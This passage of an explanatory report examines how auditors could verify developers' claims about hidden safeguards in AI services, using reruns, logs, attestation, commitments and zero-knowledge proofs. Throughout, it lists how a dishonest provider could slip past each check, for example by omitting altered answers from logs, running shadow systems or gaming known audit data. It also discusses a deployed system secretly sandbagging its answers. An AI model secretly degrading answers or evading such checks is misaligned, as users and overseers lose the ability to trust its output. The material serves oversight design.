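The audit requires little computing. Rerunning 10,000 answers in single passes would take perhaps two to seven minutes, whereas proving them at FlashProve's speed would take about 26 GPU-hours. Giving an outsider secure access to the weights and logs requires more effort.

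The limit of 0.03% assumes that the auditor recognises every affected answer. If the rerun catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand honest answers, she would get about ten false alarms in the sample, more than the three real cases she should expect at a rate of 0.03%. She would have to investigate each flagged answer, for instance by rerunning it on the same type of machine and asking the engineers what happened.

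Confirming a stated rate takes more data than ruling out a high one. If an auditor found three affected answers in 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.008% to 0.08%. Estimating a rate of 0.03% to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.3 million answers. The auditor could more easily count every trigger in the developer's log and use the random sample to check that the entries are accurate.

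These figures apply only to answers in the log. If the log omits 1% of requests and the developer altered the answers to all of them, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, a trusted machine for the reruns, and a random sample that nobody can predict. Those assumptions suit a developer defending itself against an intruder, but in an audit the developer keeps the log and may want to hide changes it made.

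An auditor can test the log by sending requests from ordinary accounts and then checking whether the log includes them. If the log omitted 1% of requests at random, 300 planted requests would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a dishonest developer would omit only the requests it had altered, so her planted requests would have to trigger the intervention. She could also compare the number of tokens in the log with the number the developer billed, although this wouldn't cover free accounts.

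Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. When the three-week test at OpenAI began, the company's monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

### Outdated findings, close ties and redacted evidence

An audit describes a system at one point in time, but developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the live service automatically.

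Recomputation helps here because an auditor who arrives in June can use it to check answers from March, provided the developer has kept the logs, seeds and old weights. She could still miss a brief intervention. If an intervention affected 0.03% of requests on one day each month, a random sample of 10,000 answers from the whole month would have only about a 10% chance of including an affected answer. She would do better to take extra samples from the days around each software update.

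The assessors may also be too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

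Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which deny the company a veto over METR's reports but don't stop it from revoking METR's access. METR's later work is some evidence against capture. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the second conclusion. But the disagreement was limited, and it doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product.

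Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares the METR team, have legal powers that METR lacks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would make auditors accountable to someone other than the companies they examine, though a developer could still refuse access unless the law required it.

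Readers also can't check evidence that is kept confidential. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

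METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing and whether METR objects, but they can't judge the evidence themselves. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations.

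A claim about a hidden intervention can need much less interpretation. An auditor could report that she reran 10,000 answers, that three contained the declared safeguard and that none contained anything undeclared. Those numbers would reveal almost nothing about how the filter works, and a second auditor could repeat the test on another sample. A positive finding would be harder to publish in full. If she found an undeclared steering vector, an explanation of how it worked might fall into the model architecture category, but under METR's terms with Anthropic, the company couldn't stop her from reporting that the vector existed.

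## Combining the methods to check one claim

Suppose a developer claims that a secret safeguard acts on at most 0.03% of requests, and only in a declared category, and that no other silent safeguard runs. The limits on the share and kind of requests are scope claims, and the denial of other safeguards is an absence claim. An auditor inside the company could investigate these claims, but customers would still need evidence that the system she examined is the one answering them. Commitments, attestation and proofs about totals can supply much of that evidence once the developer states its promises exactly.

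### The public promise

Forethought, a research organisation, proposed such promises after the Fable 5 episode. Its *Notes on Inference Integrity* starts from Claude's Constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic tells Claude there to be open about any failure to help instead of "deceptively sandbagging" its answer, which means secretly giving a worse one. The hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system do what Anthropic had told the model not to do, and Anthropic could add it without changing the Constitution.

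Forethought wants AI companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions. It also wants them to disclose any interventions they do use prominently, not in an unfamiliar section of a system card. Employees could then reasonably blow the whistle if a company broke its pledge. Forethought also wants companies' published rules for their models to cover the whole deployed system, either by extending the existing document or by adding a "system spec". It is partly worried that if a company can alter answers for one political party or one person, a government could pressure it to do so.

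Forethought describes the protection from such pledges as "rather weak" and expects third-party verification to follow. The pledge would allow the secret safeguard in this example if the developer prominently announced that it exists. It also doesn't cover undisclosed changes that apply to every answer. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow the published rules, including after release, since a company could otherwise change the rules without changing the model.

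No developer appears to have made Forethought's pledge or replied to it publicly. Anthropic's promise that users will see every fallback for frontier model development comes closest, but it covers only one safeguard.

The promise has to be precise before anyone checks it, or the developer could pick whichever definition suits the results. Suppose the safeguard alters 3,000 answers in a month when people type 4 million requests and automated agents send another 6 million. That is 0.03% of all requests, but if all the altered answers went to people, it is 0.075% of the requests they typed. A proof of either figure would be valid. The developer could also call a hidden instruction a "product setting" and leave it out of the count of safeguards. Vague wording also makes whistleblowing harder, because an employee can't easily show that the company broke a promise with no clear meaning.

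A developer could make the claim checkable by stating that the committed filter selects at most 3 in every 10,000 requests from all sources in each calendar month, and that every selected request fits a published definition of frontier model development. The developer would also state that all other answers come from the committed weights and prompts, and that nothing else changes those answers without notice.

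### Five steps

With that promise published, the developer and an auditor could proceed as follows.

| Step | What it covers | Whom or what one must trust | How a dishonest developer could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the model, filter and policy | No part of the claim alone, but it fixes what the other steps check | The hash function | Train an undeclared safeguard into the weights first |
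| Let an auditor inspect the committed files | The category and the absence of other safeguards | The auditor's skill and independence | Hide a behaviour that her tests don't trigger |
| Attest to the running service | The link between those files and users' answers | The chip maker and the machine's host | Use a stolen signing key, or send some users to other servers |
| Log a committed decision for each answer | The completeness of the count | Software that submits users' receipts | Omit answers to users who submit none |
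| Prove the monthly total and check a sample | The 0.03% limit | The proof system and the random sample | Send itself harmless requests to lower the rate |

### Commitment before inspection

The commitment has to include everything that can change an answer: the weights, filter, steering vector, hidden prompts and the code that connects them. It doesn't show whether those files are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof of inference shows only that some private weights produce the given output, so somebody still has to examine the committed files.

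The developer should commit before the auditor chooses her test requests. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a company proves that a secret model passes an audit. They knew the audit data in advance and forged training data so that a model honestly trained on it scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. A developer could similarly build a filter that stays within its category on test requests the developer already knows but not on others. The auditor therefore needs fresh requests for every audit.

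The auditor also reads the code and lists every point at which it can change an answer. Any point the promise doesn't cover is an undeclared safeguard. This inspection provides most of the evidence for the absence claim, so it matters whether she can publish what she finds. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. The developer and auditor should agree in advance that she may always publish whether each part of the promise holds, even if she isn't allowed to reveal how the filter works.

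A developer that won't show its code to a person could let an AI system read it. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside a TEE inspects the secret files, answers the verifier's questions and produces a signed record. The files never leave the TEE, which reduces the risk of a leak, but the verifier has to trust the model's judgement. With plenty of opportunity to practise, a developer could write code that looks harmless to that model.

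### Attestation that looks the same for every answer

A large service would need too much computing power to prove every answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, sampled proofs for high-volume work, and trusted hardware where the verifier is willing to trust it. The design here uses a TEE for each answer and proofs only for the monthly total and a random sample of the log.

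The TEE runs a public wrapper that loads the secret files, checks them against the published commitments and signs each question and answer. If the model runs on a GPU without its own protection, the TEE also has to check the GPU's work. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which the TEE does this with random tests of the GPU's results.

Every answer must carry the same kind of attestation, or users could tell when the safeguard fired. The wrapper can run the filter on every request and always add *bαv* to the activations, which changes nothing when *b*, the filter's decision, is 0. Song shows that failed proofs can also leak information. If rounding errors sometimes prevent an honest developer from producing a proof, the failures depend on hidden activations, and someone who sends enough queries can learn from them. The developer must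 therefore make failures independent of the filter's decision. Users may still notice the safeguard if it makes an answer obviously worse than usual.

Customers whose software ignores attestations get no protection. A developer could run the attested service for customers who check and a shadow system for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to test the checks by trying to build such shadow systems and forge attestations. They also note that little research exists on detecting changes to system prompts or filters from outside.

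### A log that users help to keep

A developer that keeps the only log can leave out the answers it altered. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a way to prevent this. It lets a company prove that a secret model, such as one that approves loans, treats two groups of people similarly. After each decision, the customer sends the auditor a hash of her question, the decision and the random numbers used. The auditor can't recover these from the hash, but if the company later changes or drops the record, its log will no longer match the hashes.

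In OATH the customer sees the decision, but here she mustn't learn whether the filter selected her request. The developer would therefore send her a signed commitment to *b* with the answer, and her software would submit a hash of the question, answer and commitment as a receipt. Answering a query this way took about a quarter of a second in the OATH experiments, which used much smaller models.

Only some customers need to submit receipts. If 1% do and the developer doesn't know which ones, a developer that omits 300 altered answers, each to a different customer, has a 95% chance of being exposed by at least one receipt. Detection is less likely if the answers all went to a few organisations, as Anthropic expected for Fable 5's original safeguard. The organisations most likely to trigger the filter should therefore submit receipts for every answer they receive.

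### A total that hides single cases

The developer now has to prove how many of the committed decisions are 1 without revealing any of them. Hash commitments can't be added up, but some other commitments can. To commit to *b*, the developer picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c = gᵇhʳ mod p*

where *g*, *h* and *p* are public. In a toy version, *g* is 2, *h* is 3 and *p* is 23. Suppose three requests have decisions 0, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 4, 2 and 3. The commitments are 12, 18 and 4. The 12 could equally well hide a 1, with 8 as the random number, so it reveals nothing about that request.

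The developer publishes the totals, 1 for the decisions and 9 for the random numbers. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get 864, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The totals give 2¹ × 3⁹ = 39,366, which also leaves 13. The verifier learns that the safeguard fired once, but not on which request. Real systems use much larger numbers. The developer also has to prove that every entry is 0 or 1. Otherwise, the developer could enter −1 to cancel out a request it had altered.

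An exact total can still reveal an individual decision. Someone who knows all but one of the decisions in a small batch, perhaps because they sent those requests, can work out the last one by subtraction. **Differential privacy** addresses this by adding random noise, so that no single record has much effect on the published result. But if the developer could choose the noise, it could hide an excess. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022), the prover (here, the developer) commits to secret bits, and public random bits then determine which of them to flip. The verifier can apply each flip to the commitment without seeing the secret bit, then check the noisy total in the same way as the exact one.

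With 1,000 noise bits, the total rises by about 500 and typically varies by about 16. Everyone can subtract the 500, and the remaining variation barely affects a count of 3,000. But the noise can hide only single requests, not thousands of copies. An evader could send the same wording 5,000 times and see whether the total rose by 5,000, and a competitor could do the same to push an honest developer over its limit. The developer would have to restrict mass repeats and should specify in its promise how to count them.

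False entries can make the total wrong, so the auditor picks some entries at random to check. For each one, the developer proves, without revealing *b*, that the committed *b* is what the committed filter gives for that request. It can also prove the answer itself, though this takes more computation. Franzese and colleagues checked 7,600 queries in a similar audit, which took about 83 minutes on a laptop using simple models. A company that misstated the difference between its two groups by a percentage point would have had at most a 5-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. A limit of 0.03% is harder to check, because if 0.03% of entries were false, a sample of 7,600 would miss all of them about one time in ten.

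### Judging the category

These proofs show that the committed filter selected the requests, but not that the requests belonged to the declared category. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether a question about scheduling jobs on 512 chips concerns frontier model development. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that there is no general way to check claims that depend on outside judgements or experiments without learning the secret data behind them, even if the prover and verifier can take much longer than the original computation did.

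One of their examples is a company that claims a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. If a business partner accepts the company's results, the company can invent them. If she orders the tests herself, she has to submit the molecule, so she learns its structure. A customer checking this developer's claim has a similar problem, because she would have to read the affected requests to judge whether they belong in the category.

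Chiesa and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the judge signs each answer, assuming secure hash functions. An auditor could read the selected requests in confidence, label each one "inside" or "outside" the category, and sign the label. The developer would then prove in zero knowledge that every entry of 1 has a signed "inside" label. Labelling 3,000 requests a month would take 50 hours at one minute each. The public would learn nothing about individual requests, but customers' privacy terms would have to allow the auditor to read them. A dishonest developer could still defeat this check by finding a lenient labeller or obtaining the labeller's signing key.

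### Hybrid systems

Nobody appears to have built this whole design, but several systems combine parts of it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI services on blockchains. A protected GPU attests to each answer, the provider must prove up to 1% of answers chosen at random, and challengers can rerun any answer and dispute it. Challengers need the weights to rerun an answer, so their checks wouldn't work for a model like Claude, whose weights are secret.

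The team reports an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of $0.07 per query, compared with about $45 if the provider proved every answer. These figures come from simulations and are inconsistent. The team says a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,200 seconds, so proving 1% of answers would add at least 12 seconds to the average delay and, at $45 per proof, $0.45 to the average cost.

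AFTUNE, a system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines commitments with trusted hardware (a TEE). The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and publishes hashes of the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The client later picks some blocks at random, and the TEE recalculates them. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten gives the client a 65% chance of detecting it. In tests on real machines, recording the hashes slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36% for language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

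AFTUNE also covers inference, but like other spot checks, it could easily miss a steering vector added in a single block. The team found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format could hide changes large enough to alter an answer, so they recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks.

Song's system checks random parts of a computation with zero-knowledge proofs instead of a TEE. Its commitment covers hidden prompts, but a separate filter needs its own commitment. By default, the system may accept an answer when just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. A steering vector at one layer of a large model could still fall below the lower limit.

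In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and then demand proofs for the answers she received. The provider proves so few answers that the service slows by only about 1%. The team assumes that a dishonest provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. In their example, auditing 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of detecting the cheating, even if the test recognises only one altered answer in a hundred. By the same calculation, detecting a safeguard that acts on 0.03% of requests would take about a million audited answers.
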